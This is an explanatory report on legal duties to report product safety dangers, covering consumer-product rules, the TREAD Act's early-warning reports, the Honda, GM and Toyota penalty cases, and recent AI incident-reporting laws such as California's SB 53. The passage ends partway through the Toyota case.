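# Mandatory safety-reporting duties with penalties for concealment, from the TREAD Act to SB 53

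## What a safety-reporting duty requires and how companies can evade it

A safety-reporting duty legally requires a company to tell a public authority about specified dangers, accidents or test findings connected with its products. In the United States, makers of cars, drugs, medical devices and household goods have such duties, and the TREAD Act, a vehicle-safety law of 2000, extended carmakers' duties. More recently, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed similar duties on developers of the most capable AI models.

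These laws exist because companies learn of dangers in their products before regulators do. Customers complain to the company, broken units are returned to it, and its own engineers run the tests, while a regulator may see nothing until many people have been injured. But the company also has the most to lose by reporting a danger, because a report can lead to a recall, give evidence to people who are suing, or prompt restrictions on sales. Penalties for failing to report make staying silent risky too.

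### The seven parts of a reporting duty

Anyone drafting a safety-reporting duty must decide seven things: who must report; what event or knowledge makes a report due (the trigger); how soon the company must report (the reporting deadline); what the report must contain; who receives it and who else may see it; which documents the company must keep so that an authority can check the report (record retention); and what the penalty is for failing to comply (the sanction).

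Brightwell, a hypothetical company, has sold 40,000 electric space heaters through a chain of hardware shops. One Monday an engineer opens a returned heater and finds the plug connector charred. Three customers have already written in about a burning smell, but nobody has been injured. In the United States, Brightwell would be regulated by the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods. The Commission (2019) has explained how it interprets the duty in enough detail to illustrate nearly every part of it.

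The duty binds manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers, so both Brightwell and the hardware chain must report. A shop can meet its obligation easily, for instance by writing to the manufacturer and sending the agency a copy of the letter. A firm may stay silent only if it actually knows that the agency already has adequate information. Brightwell therefore cannot count on keeping the matter secret.

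A firm must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A charred connector and three complaints probably meet that test. *Duty to Report to CPSC*, a Consumer Product Safety Commission guide for businesses, states explicitly that the duty applies before anyone is harmed, so Brightwell cannot wait for a fire. It also relays the staff's advice to report when in doubt.

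Brightwell must report within 24 hours if the information is clearly reportable. If it isn't, the firm may investigate first, ordinarily for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency will treat the firm as knowing whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The agency also ordinarily allows at most five working days for information to pass from an employee who can grasp its significance to the executive responsible for reporting. Together, these periods come to about 16 working days, a little over three weeks from the Monday on which the engineer opened the heater. A dispute over lateness will depend largely on which day the count began.

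The first report needs to give only the product, the suspected defect, the risk, and the name of the person reporting. A full report follows, with the number of heaters in homes and in shops, copies or a summary of the complaints, and a chronology that starts from the first information that led to the report. Brightwell therefore has to write down what happened on the Monday, which shows whether it reported promptly. The chief executive signs unless the company has formally delegated the task.

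At first, the report usually goes only to the agency. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the law bars its staff from disclosing a report publicly unless the manufacturer consents or the agency has filed a complaint over the hazard, reached a settlement about the product, or published a finding on public health or safety. Confidentiality gives Brightwell less to fear from reporting, but it leaves heater owners uninformed while the staff evaluate the risk. Brightwell's risk is lower still because it may report while denying that the heater is defective, and many reports lead to no corrective action.

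Investigators need retained records to check whether a company that reported "three complaints" received only three. The Consumer Product Safety Act (text on govinfo) makes failing to establish or maintain required records a separate violation. For Brightwell, the useful records would be the customers' letters, the engineer's notes and the test logs. A knowing violation of the Act carries a civil penalty, and one that is both knowing and wilful can bring a criminal penalty.

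### Late, missing and false reports, and not looking

Suppose the engineer's note sits with a committee until June, when Brightwell files a complete and honest report. The report is late, and people kept using the heaters for months, but the agency now has what it needs to act.

A missing report is harder to deal with. Brightwell might quietly fit a better connector to new heaters and leave the 40,000 old ones where they are. The Consumer Product Safety Commission includes safety-related design changes in the information a firm must evaluate when deciding whether to report, so the new connector could later count against the company. But someone first has to notice that no report came. Manufacturers must separately report certain lawsuits, and the agency expects a hazard report long before a lawsuit ends, so a lawsuit report with no earlier hazard report suggests that one is missing. Workers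 can also alert the government, and federal law forbids employers in the industry to retaliate against those who give it information about violations.

Brightwell could also report on time but list three complaints when its files hold forty, or leave out a laboratory test in which a connector caught fire. A false report can do more damage than no report, because the agency's staff may rely on it and close the matter. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully falsifies or conceals a material fact in a report to the agency faces prosecution under the general federal statute on false statements to the government.

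Concealment means knowingly withholding or falsifying information that a reporting duty covers. It does not include reports that a disorganised company sent late or forgot to send. A deliberately withheld report and a forgotten one look the same to a regulator. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, which is one more reason for record retention.

The fourth failure leaves the least evidence. After hearing the engineer's warning, a manager cancels the laboratory test so that no result will exist. Brightwell now has no finding to report and has made no false statement. A law that punishes only bad reports does not cover this conduct and even rewards it, because a company that tests less has less to disclose.

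Lawmakers and regulators can respond by requiring companies to look for safety risks. NHTSA (2016), the US vehicle-safety regulator, said in an enforcement bulletin on automated driving technology that manufacturers have a continuing obligation to proactively identify and mitigate safety risks, including risks that surface after a vehicle has been operating safely. The bulletin is non-binding guidance. Alternatively, lawmakers and regulators can treat a company as if it had looked, which depends on how the law defines knowledge.

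### What "knew", "should have known" and "reasonably believes" mean

A company's knowledge is spread across its employees, files and committees, so any reporting duty triggered by knowledge must specify whose knowledge counts and how certain it must be.

Under the narrowest version, the government must prove that the company actually knew. US vehicle law comes close to this. Under the rule set out in NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with General Motors, a manufacturer must notify the regulator within five working days after it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. In an earlier case, the government tried to stretch the standard by alleging that the manufacturer had determined, "or should have determined", that there was a defect. But the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), required proof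 both that the manufacturer knew of the defect and that it had made a good-faith determination about safety. If Brightwell's duty begins only with a decision by its safety committee, the company can avoid reporting by never convening the committee.

The "should have known" standard closes much of that gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its circumstances would know, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. The penalty provision of the Consumer Product Safety Act, also on govinfo, defines "knowingly" in nearly the same terms, so a firm can commit a "knowing" violation even if nobody there knew. Forty complaints in a mailbox that nobody at Brightwell opens would count as known, and the result of the cancelled test probably would too, if a careful company would have run the test.

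"Reasonably believes" deals with a different problem, which is how certain a company must be before it has to report. Under this trigger, a report is due once the company believes, on reasonable grounds, that a reportable event has occurred, even if it cannot yet confirm the cause. The consumer-product test is similar but stricter, because it depends on what one *could* reasonably conclude from the information, so a firm cannot plead that it drew no conclusion. The engineer's charred connector would be enough under either wording. Unlike "should have known", which covers facts the company never learned, "reasonably believes" covers facts it has learned but would prefer to keep studying. A duty can include both, and the consumer-product duty in effect does.

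Deliberate ignorance is not a complete defence, even where the law requires actual knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a patent case reproduced on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manager who cancels a test because of the engineer's warning meets both requirements. A company that never budgeted for testing probably meets neither, because the Court limited the doctrine to conduct worse than recklessness or negligence. An actual-knowledge law therefore doesn't cover many failures to investigate.

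### Penalties and settlements

A civil penalty is money the government can obtain without a criminal charge. The government generally has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and nobody goes to prison. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, the amount depends on factors such as the severity of the risk, whether anyone was injured, and the number of defective products. Statutes usually set a maximum for each violation and often a ceiling on the total, which can matter more. In 2014, as NHTSA explained in its order, vehicle law treated each vehicle as a separate violation worth up to $7,000 but capped a related series of violations at $35 million. A carmaker reached the cap at 5,000 vehicles, so a defect in two million cars carried the same maximum penalty.

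Criminal penalties can include prison for individuals, but they require a prosecutor, proof beyond reasonable doubt and, for most reporting offences, a guilty state of mind. The higher burden of proof is one reason many cases settle.

A consent order is a settlement in which a company accepts penalties and obligations set by a regulator. In the 2014 NHTSA order, the company admitted that it had missed the five-day deadline, paid a civil penalty and accepted three years of supervised obligations, with monthly meetings for at least the first year. One clause addressed the problem of the committee that never meets by barring the company from postponing a recall decision because it had not yet identified the precise cause of a defect. The order released the company from further civil penalties for its lateness but left open the possibility of criminal liability. Consumer Product Safety Commission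 consent orders, by contrast, may state that the firm does not admit that a hazard existed or that it had anything to report, although the agency can still pursue reporting violations separately.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but later drop them, without a conviction, if the company meets set conditions. For example, a Justice Department agreement with General Motors had two kinds of attachments: the charges (one under the false-statements statute and one for wire fraud) and a statement of facts containing the company's admissions. If a company breaks such an agreement, prosecutors can pursue the charges they have already filed, and the company has already conceded much of the evidence.

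### Why lawmakers turned to reporting duties for AI

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars for advice on governing advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), devotes a chapter to adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for collecting reports of harm once a product is in use. Its main argument is that nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose model might cause harm, but a duty to report outcomes such as injury or property damage lets a regulator learn of dangers it had not listed. The burden on developers is also relatively light, since they have to report only when something has gone wrong.

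The chapter notes that somebody has to read the reports, and that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Overly broad criteria bury important reports among trivial ones, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in. They would also combine mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

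Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They infer that reporting systems may work better for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or when the law offers safe harbours and other incentives to report. In aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator. An AI developer may not share the regulator's interest in disclosing an embarrassing incident, and the chapter offers less help with such cases. Its list of what a reporting system must specify covers the events, the information, the reporters and the recipients, but not deadlines, record retention or sanctions. Three months later, California's legislature included a deadline and civil penalties in SB 53, after finding that voluntary reporting by developers was not consistent or sufficient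 across the industry, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

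## The TREAD Act and early-warning reports on cars

### What Ford and Firestone knew

Ford introduced the Explorer, a sport-utility vehicle, in model year 1991 with tyres that Firestone had designed for it. From 1996 Firestone received many claims alleging that the tread and a steel belt had separated from the rest of the tyre. A vehicle that lost a tread could roll over. The rollovers killed at least 270 people, according to an NHTSA tally cited in FenderBender's *Safety Advocates and Families Urge Congress to End Secrecy on Vehicle Safety*.

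The companies received a second warning in mid-1997, when Ford dealers in the Middle East began reporting similar failures in a larger version of the tyre. Ford and Firestone ran tests and then carried out limited recalls in the Middle East, Venezuela, Malaysia and Thailand in 1999 and early 2000. No law required Ford to tell NHTSA about these recalls, because its duty to report safety campaigns covered only those in the United States.

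NHTSA opened an initial inquiry only in March 2000, based on 25 complaints. Firestone agreed to a recall that August. The chairman of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation put its size at 14.4 million tyres.

Congress held hearings in September. In its report on the bill, *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), the House Committee on Commerce blamed two failures. NHTSA had lacked data it needed, above all on foreign recalls and the companies' internal claims records, and had made poor use of the data it did have, including a warning from a large car insurer. The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, and it became law on 1 November 2000. The law did much more to address the first failure than the second, on which it mainly ordered NHTSA to review how it decides to open investigations.

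### The defect notice

Carmakers had to report safety defects to NHTSA long before the TREAD Act. Under *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (part 573 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations), a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days after determining that it is related to safety. The deadline already existed when Carter (1971), in the NHTSA letter *FMVSR Interpretation*, answered a request from the truck maker International Harvester to extend it to 15 days.

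The five days begin only with that decision, so a company can delay the notice by deciding later. The first notice has to identify the manufacturer, the vehicles and the defect. The company can add the remaining details once it has them, and a recall follows the notice.

The TREAD Act closed the reporting gap exposed by the foreign tyre recalls. A manufacturer now has five working days to tell NHTSA that it has decided on a safety campaign abroad, or that a foreign government has ordered one, if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. This duty is harder to put off than one that depends on deciding that a defect exists, because a decision to run a recall in Venezuela is a much more definite event.

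### The quarterly early-warning reports

The Act's larger innovation was the early-warning report, which a carmaker sends every quarter whether or not anyone has found a defect. NHTSA wrote the rules (part 579) in July 2002, and manufacturers began submitting data in 2003. The full duty applies to makers of tyres and child seats, and to companies that make or sell at least 5,000 cars or other light vehicles a year in the United States. The thresholds for buses and emergency vehicles are lower. Smaller vehicle makers report only when they receive a claim or notice about a death.

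NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress, sets out what a large carmaker must send for each model, going back ten model years:

| Information | What the company sends |
|---|---|
| Production | Number of vehicles made |
| Deaths and injuries | An entry for every incident in which a claim or notice blames a defect, with the vehicle, date, place, number of casualties and suspected component |
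| Property damage claims | Counts by component |
| Consumer complaints | Counts by component |
| Warranty claims paid | Counts by component |
| Field reports (accounts of a failure or other problem by the company's staff or representatives) | Counts by component, plus copies of most reports that do not come from dealers |

Light-vehicle makers sort their counts into 25 categories, such as steering, air bags, seat belts and fire.

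Reporting raw data leaves a company less room for judgement because the duty depends on what has arrived in its files. Suppose 60 drivers write to say their engines cut out on the motorway. Under the defect-notice rule, the company can spend months debating whether it has a defect and whether stalling is a safety matter, but the early-warning rule requires it to add all 60 complaints to that quarter's count, even those it finds unconvincing. The definition of a field report, for instance, covers accounts "regardless of whether verified or assessed to be lacking in merit". Violations are also easier to prove, since an investigator can compare the reported count with the letters on file and need not show what any executive believed.

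Someone still has to judge which category a problem belongs in, and except for deaths and injuries, the company need not report a problem that fits none of them, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. NHTSA's rules also exempt field reports covered by attorney-client privilege. The Act does little about companies that avoid looking for problems, because the duty covers only information they already have. A carmaker that sends out fewer engineers to examine wrecks will have fewer field reports to submit.

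### How long carmakers must keep the records

A third set of rules (part 576) governs record retention. For decades, makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats had to keep documents about possible safety malfunctions for five years. In December 2015 Congress ordered NHTSA, in a transport law called the FAST Act, to raise the period to at least ten years. NHTSA's final rule took effect almost nine years later, on 15 October 2024, and also covers records that companies already held on that date.

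NHTSA chose not to extend the retention rule written specifically for checking early-warning reports, so companies still have to keep the underlying documents for only five years. Many of those documents probably also count as malfunction records, which companies have to keep for the longer period.

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, had asked that manufacturers be required to keep records for at least 20 years. It pointed out that 44% of the 43 defect petitions and investigations then open concerned products that had gone into production more than ten years earlier, and that documents revealing a design flaw may date from years before the first sale. NHTSA replied that manufacturers generally keep records for longer than the law requires and that the agency can prove a defect from a vehicle's performance alone. The first reply is a weak defence of the rule, because a company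 that fears an investigation has the most reason to delete records as soon as the law allows. The average American car was 12.6 years old in 2024, and owners are entitled to free recall repairs for 15 years.

### Fines and the criminal provision

Before 2000, the maximum fine for a manufacturer was $1,000 per violation and $800,000 for a related series of violations. The TREAD Act raised those limits to $5,000 and $15 million. It also introduced fines for breaking the reporting requirements, of up to $5,000 per violation per day, to a maximum of $15 million. At $5,000 a day, the fine for a single missing report would take more than eight years to reach that maximum.

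Congress raised the maximum penalty to $35 million in the 2012 transport law MAP-21, then to $105 million in the FAST Act of 2015, with a limit of $21,000 per violation. By 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the overall maximum to about $139 million, more than 170 times the limit when Firestone received its first claims. For a defect in millions of cars, that is still well under $100 per vehicle.

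The Act also made falsifying or withholding information covered by the reporting requirements punishable by up to 15 years in prison, compared with five under the general false-statements statute (*Criminal Penalties*, section 30170 of title 49 of the U.S. Code). To convict, prosecutors must prove that the person violated the general statute and specifically intended to mislead the government about a safety defect, and that the defect has caused death or serious injury.

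A safe harbour protects people who correct a false or missing report within a reasonable time, which NHTSA defines by regulation, if they did not know at the time of the violation that it would result in an accident causing death or serious injury. The House committee's version required only the timely correction, and Congress added the condition about knowledge in the final Act.

It is unclear whether prosecutors have ever charged anyone under section 30170. They did not use it against General Motors, and they have reasons to prefer other laws, such as those on wire fraud and false statements. Section 30170 requires proof of a narrower intent, and the Attorney General may bring a case under it only if the Secretary of Transportation asks, a condition the other laws do not have. The 15-year sentence may still deter some people, but the threat is less convincing because two departments must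 agree to bring a case.

### Whether the data led to earlier recalls

There is little direct evidence of the early-warning reports' effect. *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine*, by Safety Research & Strategies, a vehicle-safety research firm critical of NHTSA, quotes two counts that the agency published. In the first, early-warning data had contributed to 150 preliminary evaluations (the first stage of an investigation) since 2004 and had prompted 31 of them. In the second, which ran to October 2011, the data had contributed to 225 investigations and had prompted 68 on its own. The reports therefore started some investigations that NHTSA might otherwise have opened later or not at all, but neither count shows how many recalls followed or how much sooner they came. NHTSA's chief counsel told a legal conference that the data was "not early and it's sometimes really not a great warning".

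A defect in General Motors cars is a better test, because auditors later traced what information NHTSA had received and how the agency handled it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models could slip out of the "run" position when a driver's knee brushed the keys. The engine then shut off and the air bags stopped working. General Motors recalled the first cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims.

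The Secretary of Transportation asked the department's Inspector General, an independent auditor, to find out whether NHTSA had held the relevant information all along. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015) is based on work from May 2014 to April 2015. Auditors searched NHTSA's defect database, reviewed its investigation proposals from 2013, interviewed all twelve employees who screened early-warning data and complaints, and attended the meetings where officials decide which defects to investigate. The audit is mainly an assessment of NHTSA because the auditors did not examine whether General Motors had disclosed everything it should have.

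NHTSA had held the information for years. Between 2003 and 2013, General Motors sent NHTSA about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars the company later recalled. In a March 2005 field report, a GM employee described a Cobalt stalling on a highway after a knee hit the key holder.

General Motors' coding made these reports hard to connect. The company filed the 2005 report under engine and engine cooling, a very similar one from 2007 under electrical, and a service bulletin about the same problem under steering. It filed a fatal Cobalt crash as involving none of the listed components, although a Wisconsin state trooper had identified the ignition switch in the attached report as the likely reason the air bags failed. Two NHTSA employees reviewed that file in 2007, and neither recorded the trooper's conclusion.

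Even so, an early-warning analyst flagged a pattern of air bags failing to deploy in Cobalts in March 2007. In September a screener proposed an investigation, citing 4 deaths, 11 injuries and 29 crashes. A panel turned the proposal down in November without documenting why. Staff told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how the air bags worked, and one investigator had calculated that the Cobalt's complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel asked for someone to keep monitoring the problem, but the screener who had the job left in 2008 and nobody took it over. In 2011, almost three years before the recall, NHTSA ranked 22 vehicles with possible air bag problems, and the Cobalt came second for injuries and fourth for deaths.

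The Cobalt case suggests that early-warning reports can reveal a pattern years before a recall, but are of no use if the regulator misjudges that pattern. Complete and consistently coded reports would have helped, but the panel would not have learned from them how the air bags worked.

### Why NHTSA struggled to use the reports

The auditors also found that NHTSA was not checking the reports properly. The head of its defects office told them that the office relied on the "honor system". The agency had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records for compliance with the early-warning rules. Its staff requested the underlying documents about 23 times a year between 2006 and 2009, but only about four times a year between 2010 and 2014, because their workload had grown. In 2004 they discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not sending the required data, but they took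 no action until 2014. They were also slow to act on Honda, which they had questioned about inconsistencies years before it admitted omitting about 1,700 claims.

Companies could make the reports less useful without omitting anything. Staff said that some manufacturers avoided the word "fire" in field reports by writing phrases such as "strange odor", which kept the incident out of the fire category. Manufacturers also categorized some problems inconsistently for innocent reasons. A car may have more than 15,000 components, while the rules at the time offered 24 categories, so a faulty air bag part inside a seat could reasonably go under air bags, seats or electrical system. When manufacturers asked which to choose, NHTSA let them decide.

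Differences between companies are hard to interpret for the same reason. Safety Research & Strategies' *Elective Warning Reports Redux* found that General Motors filed one death or injury report for every 1,524 vehicles sold from 2004 to 2013. Chrysler filed one for every 4,167 from 2004 to 2008 and one for every 8,329 from 2009 to 2013. Chrysler's cars may have been safer, or its customers less inclined to sue, but a regulator that rarely checks the files cannot rule out underreporting.

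NHTSA's analysis also had faults. Its staff ran statistical tests on the counts without first estimating what the results would look like if no defect existed, so they could not tell a real warning from chance variation. The people interpreting the tests had no training in statistics. A program that sorted field reports could not read the .docx files that General Motors began sending in 2012. As a result, staff read only one of 13 air-bag reports from 2012 and 2013 that may have involved the ignition defect, and they noticed the problem only after the recall. The defect screeners preferred complaints sent directly to NHTSA, partly because the quarterly data could be months old. But about 330 of those complaints arrived each working day, and one employee did the first sorting, often spending only seconds on each.

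### Reforms since 2015

The Inspector General made 17 recommendations, including regular checks on whether manufacturers' data is complete. NHTSA accepted all of them. It also pointed out in its reply that 8 defect screeners, 4 early-warning analysts and 16 investigators had received more than 1.6 million records over the previous decade. It promised to create a new training plan, keep better records of why it declined to investigate, and continue following up every early-warning report involving a death.

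Later audits found slow progress. In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA had written a training plan in response to a 2011 audit but had not carried it out. The Inspector General's later audit of the defects office, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), made 12 more recommendations. According to Global News, 26 of the 27 investigations in the audit's sample from 2018 and 2019 had missed NHTSA's own targets for timeliness. Such delays reduce the benefit of faster reporting by carmakers.

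NHTSA's 2023 report to Congress is more useful for designing a reporting duty, because the agency assessed which kinds of data had helped it. It found that death and injury claims, property damage claims, foreign recalls, companies' service bulletins and copies of field reports were the most effective. Bare counts of consumer complaints and field reports were the least effective, and also a heavy burden on manufacturers. Engineers can learn what to look for from a description of one stalled Cobalt, but not from a total of 412 electrical complaints.

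The agency proposed 24 changes. Companies would report deaths, injuries and property damage monthly, listing each incident separately, for vehicles up to 15 years old. They would also submit field reports from dealers. The most ambitious proposal would require certain manufacturers to send NHTSA a list, every two months, of the possible safety problems they were evaluating internally. This would fill the gap between the two existing duties, because a company would have to disclose that it was studying a fault well before it decided whether the fault was a defect. It might also discourage some companies from opening a formal evaluation.

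The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objected that NHTSA had not properly weighed the extra burden against the practical benefit. NHTSA said in 2023 that it expected to propose the changes as regulations. In a 2025 notice, NHTSA still listed the counts of complaints and field reports among the current duties.

### The dispute over secrecy

Manufacturers and safety advocates have argued since the beginning over who may see the data. Safety Research & Strategies maintains that the Act presumed most of it would be public. The House committee's bill was at least partly more restrictive. One clause allowed the Secretary of Transportation to use an existing disclosure power to release early-warning information only after determining that disclosure would help carry out the recall laws.

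The public saw none of the early-warning data for the first five years. Tyre makers and Public Citizen, a consumer group, fought in court over access to the tyre claims. According to NHTSA's *Public Release of EWR Data*, the agency opened part of the database on 10 September 2008. Anyone can now search the death, injury and property damage claims and the production figures for light vehicles. NHTSA's *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* lists warranty claims, field reports, consumer complaints and the production figures for other vehicles as still confidential.

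Carmakers have a commercial reason to want the data kept secret, since rivals could learn from their warranty claims which parts fail and how often. Advocates and bereaved families have urged Congress to open the files, arguing that the public needs safety information to protect itself. The Wisconsin crash supports their argument. The trooper who blamed the ignition switch had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints from other Cobalt owners whose engines had shut off while they were driving. He made the connection that NHTSA's defect investigators missed, although they had far more data. Of the categories that remain secret, field reports would probably help outsiders most, because they describe individual failures in detail. Publishing the complaint counts would add much less, because NHTSA itself has found little use for them.

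## Honda, General Motors and Toyota: penalties for late, missing and false reports

Between March 2014 and September 2015, three carmakers settled with the US government over safety information they had failed to pass on. Honda paid $70 million after leaving most of its death and injury claims out of its early-warning reports. General Motors paid $935 million after waiting about 20 months to report the ignition-switch defect, and Toyota paid $1.2 billion after misleading customers and NHTSA about cars that accelerated on their own.

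### Honda's missing claims

From July 2003 to June 2014, Honda reported 1,144 death and injury claims to NHTSA and omitted 1,729, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. NHTSA received about 40% of the claims Honda should have reported.

Honda asked a lawyer at a firm it already employed to find out why incidents were missing from its early-warning reports. The resulting *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein 2014) traced many of the omissions to one box on a computer form. The early-warning rules cover only written claims. When a customer phoned Honda about a serious injury, an assistant in the legal department opened a file and often left the "written claim received" date blank. If the customer later sent a letter, the incident became reportable, but nobody went back to fill in the date. The program that collected incidents for Honda's regulatory office skipped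 every file without that date. The assistants did not know this, and neither did the people who wrote their manual in 2007 and revised it in 2011.

Honda also had hundreds of internal codes for the type of problem, which its staff had to match to about 20 categories in NHTSA's rules. Nobody had matched the general heading "brakes" to a category, so the program dropped any incident that an assistant filed under it, though it passed on incidents filed under "lack of anti-lock brakes".

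These data errors explain only 431 of the missing reports. The other 1,298, three-quarters of the total, resulted from the way Honda read the law, according to Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014). The early-warning rules cover notices that a carmaker has "received", which Honda took to exclude documents that its own investigators had obtained. Under this reading, a police report blaming an air bag would count if the driver mailed it to Honda, but not if Honda's investigator collected it from the police. Honda later conceded that this reading was wrong. Klein found no records from the time showing who had set up the procedures.

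Klein saw no sign of deliberate concealment. The same blank dates appeared in files on pressure washers and rototillers, which the rules do not cover, and the missing incidents were spread across car models roughly in line with sales. This is reasonable evidence about how the data errors began, but it comes from 396 files in the first stage of the review, before Klein's team had identified the other 1,298. It also does not explain why Honda left the errors uncorrected once people knew about them.

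A Honda employee noticed the underreporting in 2011, but nobody followed it up. NHTSA then discovered it because of defective air bag inflators made by Takata, a parts supplier, which could burst and injure people with shards of metal. In December 2011 Honda sent NHTSA a list of the deaths and injuries the inflators had caused in its cars, and NHTSA's staff noticed that some were missing from Honda's early-warning reports. They phoned Honda in January 2012. Honda agreed to investigate and report back, but never did. It told its assistants to record all new injury claims as written ones and reviewed just over 100 old files, so its later reports improved while NHTSA remained unaware of the backlog of unreported claims. Klein suggests that the people who knew more was needed may each have thought someone else was handling it.

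The matter came up again in 2014, after the Center for Auto Safety accused Honda of failing to report two Takata incidents (The Truth About Cars, 2014, *Honda Admits Underreporting US Death, Injury Claims Since 2003*). Honda commissioned Klein's audit that September, and NHTSA opened a formal inquiry on 30 October. Eight of the missing reports involved burst Takata inflators (Nawaguna, 2015, *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting car deaths*). Honda had told NHTSA about those eight during the Takata inquiry, but NHTSA may have had no other source for most of the remaining 1,721.

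In its consent order with NHTSA, signed in December 2014, Honda admitted the violations and agreed to pay two penalties of $35 million, each the legal maximum for a related series of violations. One was for the 1,729 missing death and injury reports, which works out to about $20,200 per report. The other was for wrongly excluding warranty claims such as goodwill repairs and work under special warranty extensions.

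Honda also had to add the missing incidents to NHTSA's database, write down its reporting procedures, train staff every year and commission two outside audits whose results would be public. These obligations addressed the causes of the failure more directly than the fine did. When it announced the settlement, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) noted that the cap had limited the fines. It also promoted a bill to raise the cap to $300 million, nearly three times the limit Congress approved later that year.

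### General Motors' late recall

General Motors had evidence that its ignition switch was weak before it sold any cars with the switch. Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the key turned too easily, but the engineer in charge approved the switch, according to the statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The company accepted that statement as accurate. In June 2005 two safety executives test-drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could shut off the engine, but the company told the press that it did not consider this a safety concern. It had also rejected an improved key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

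Some employees made the fault harder to find. A senior manager kept the word "stall" out of a 2005 bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch ordered a stronger one for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without dismantling them. Only about 430 customers received the small key insert that the bulletin offered.

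The engineers who decided against a recall in 2005 apparently had not realised that the switch also cut power to the air bags. Others made the connection in spring 2012, when a group visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily the key turned in an old Cobalt and one of them bought fish scales to measure the force. The next day an engineer told his boss that the switch was probably why air bags had failed, and the boss told a senior safety manager and a company lawyer. A more careful study in May confirmed that most of the cars tested from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the company's own standard for the force needed to turn the key.

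Prosecutors counted the delay from that spring. Over the next year and a half, the staff involved looked for an affordable repair, tried to work out exactly which cars needed it, and prepared answers for NHTSA and the public. They kept the matter outside the normal recall process. In October 2012 and November 2013, General Motors gave NHTSA presentations about how promptly it dealt with defects but did not mention the switch. In June 2013, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his Cobalt hit trees and the air bag failed to deploy.

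General Motors' investigators could not understand why later Cobalts were unaffected, because the new switch had the same part number as the old one. Lawyers for crash victims discovered the change before the company's investigators did. In April 2013 a lawyer suing over a fatal crash in Georgia showed the engineer responsible for the switch X-ray photographs of an early switch and a later one, which had a much longer plunger. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but the next day he took two switches apart and saw the difference himself. General Motors settled the case for $5 million in August, after its outside lawyers warned that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective. It received the supplier's record of the 2006 change in October and notified NHTSA on 7 February 2014.

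A committee of three vice-presidents had the authority to recall the cars and had voted to do so on 31 January. The notice met the five-day deadline exactly if the count began with that vote. NHTSA and the prosecutors counted from when staff knew of the defect. Because General Motors admitted in both settlements that it had reported late, no court had to rule on whether a company can postpone its duty to report by delaying a committee's vote.

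In 2014 NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, the maximum civil penalty, or less than $18 for each of the more than 2 million cars recalled by that March. A deferred prosecution agreement in September 2015 cost the company another $900 million and placed it under an independent monitor for three years. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries by then, although the company acknowledged only 15 deaths in the agreement.

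### Toyota's false assurances

Toyota's case concerned two faults that could make a car accelerate on its own. A loose or badly fitting floor mat could trap the accelerator pedal at or near full throttle, and a plastic part inside some pedals could make them stick partway down.

NHTSA had investigated the floor mats in 2007. Toyota's engineers found at the time that the design of several models made the mats more likely to trap the accelerator pedal, but the company did not share their results with NHTSA and agreed to recall only 55,000 mats. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Toyota accepted, quotes an internal email in which an employee celebrated this outcome and estimated that a pedal recall could have cost more than $100 million.

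On 28 August 2009 a Lexus fitted with the wrong floor mat sped out of control in San Diego and crashed, killing a family of four. Before the crash, someone in the car told an emergency operator that the accelerator was stuck. Toyota then agreed to recall eight models that NHTSA had identified, and assured customers that it had "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration. But the recall left out the Corolla, one of Toyota's best-selling cars in the United States, even though tests that autumn placed it among the worst models for trapped pedals.

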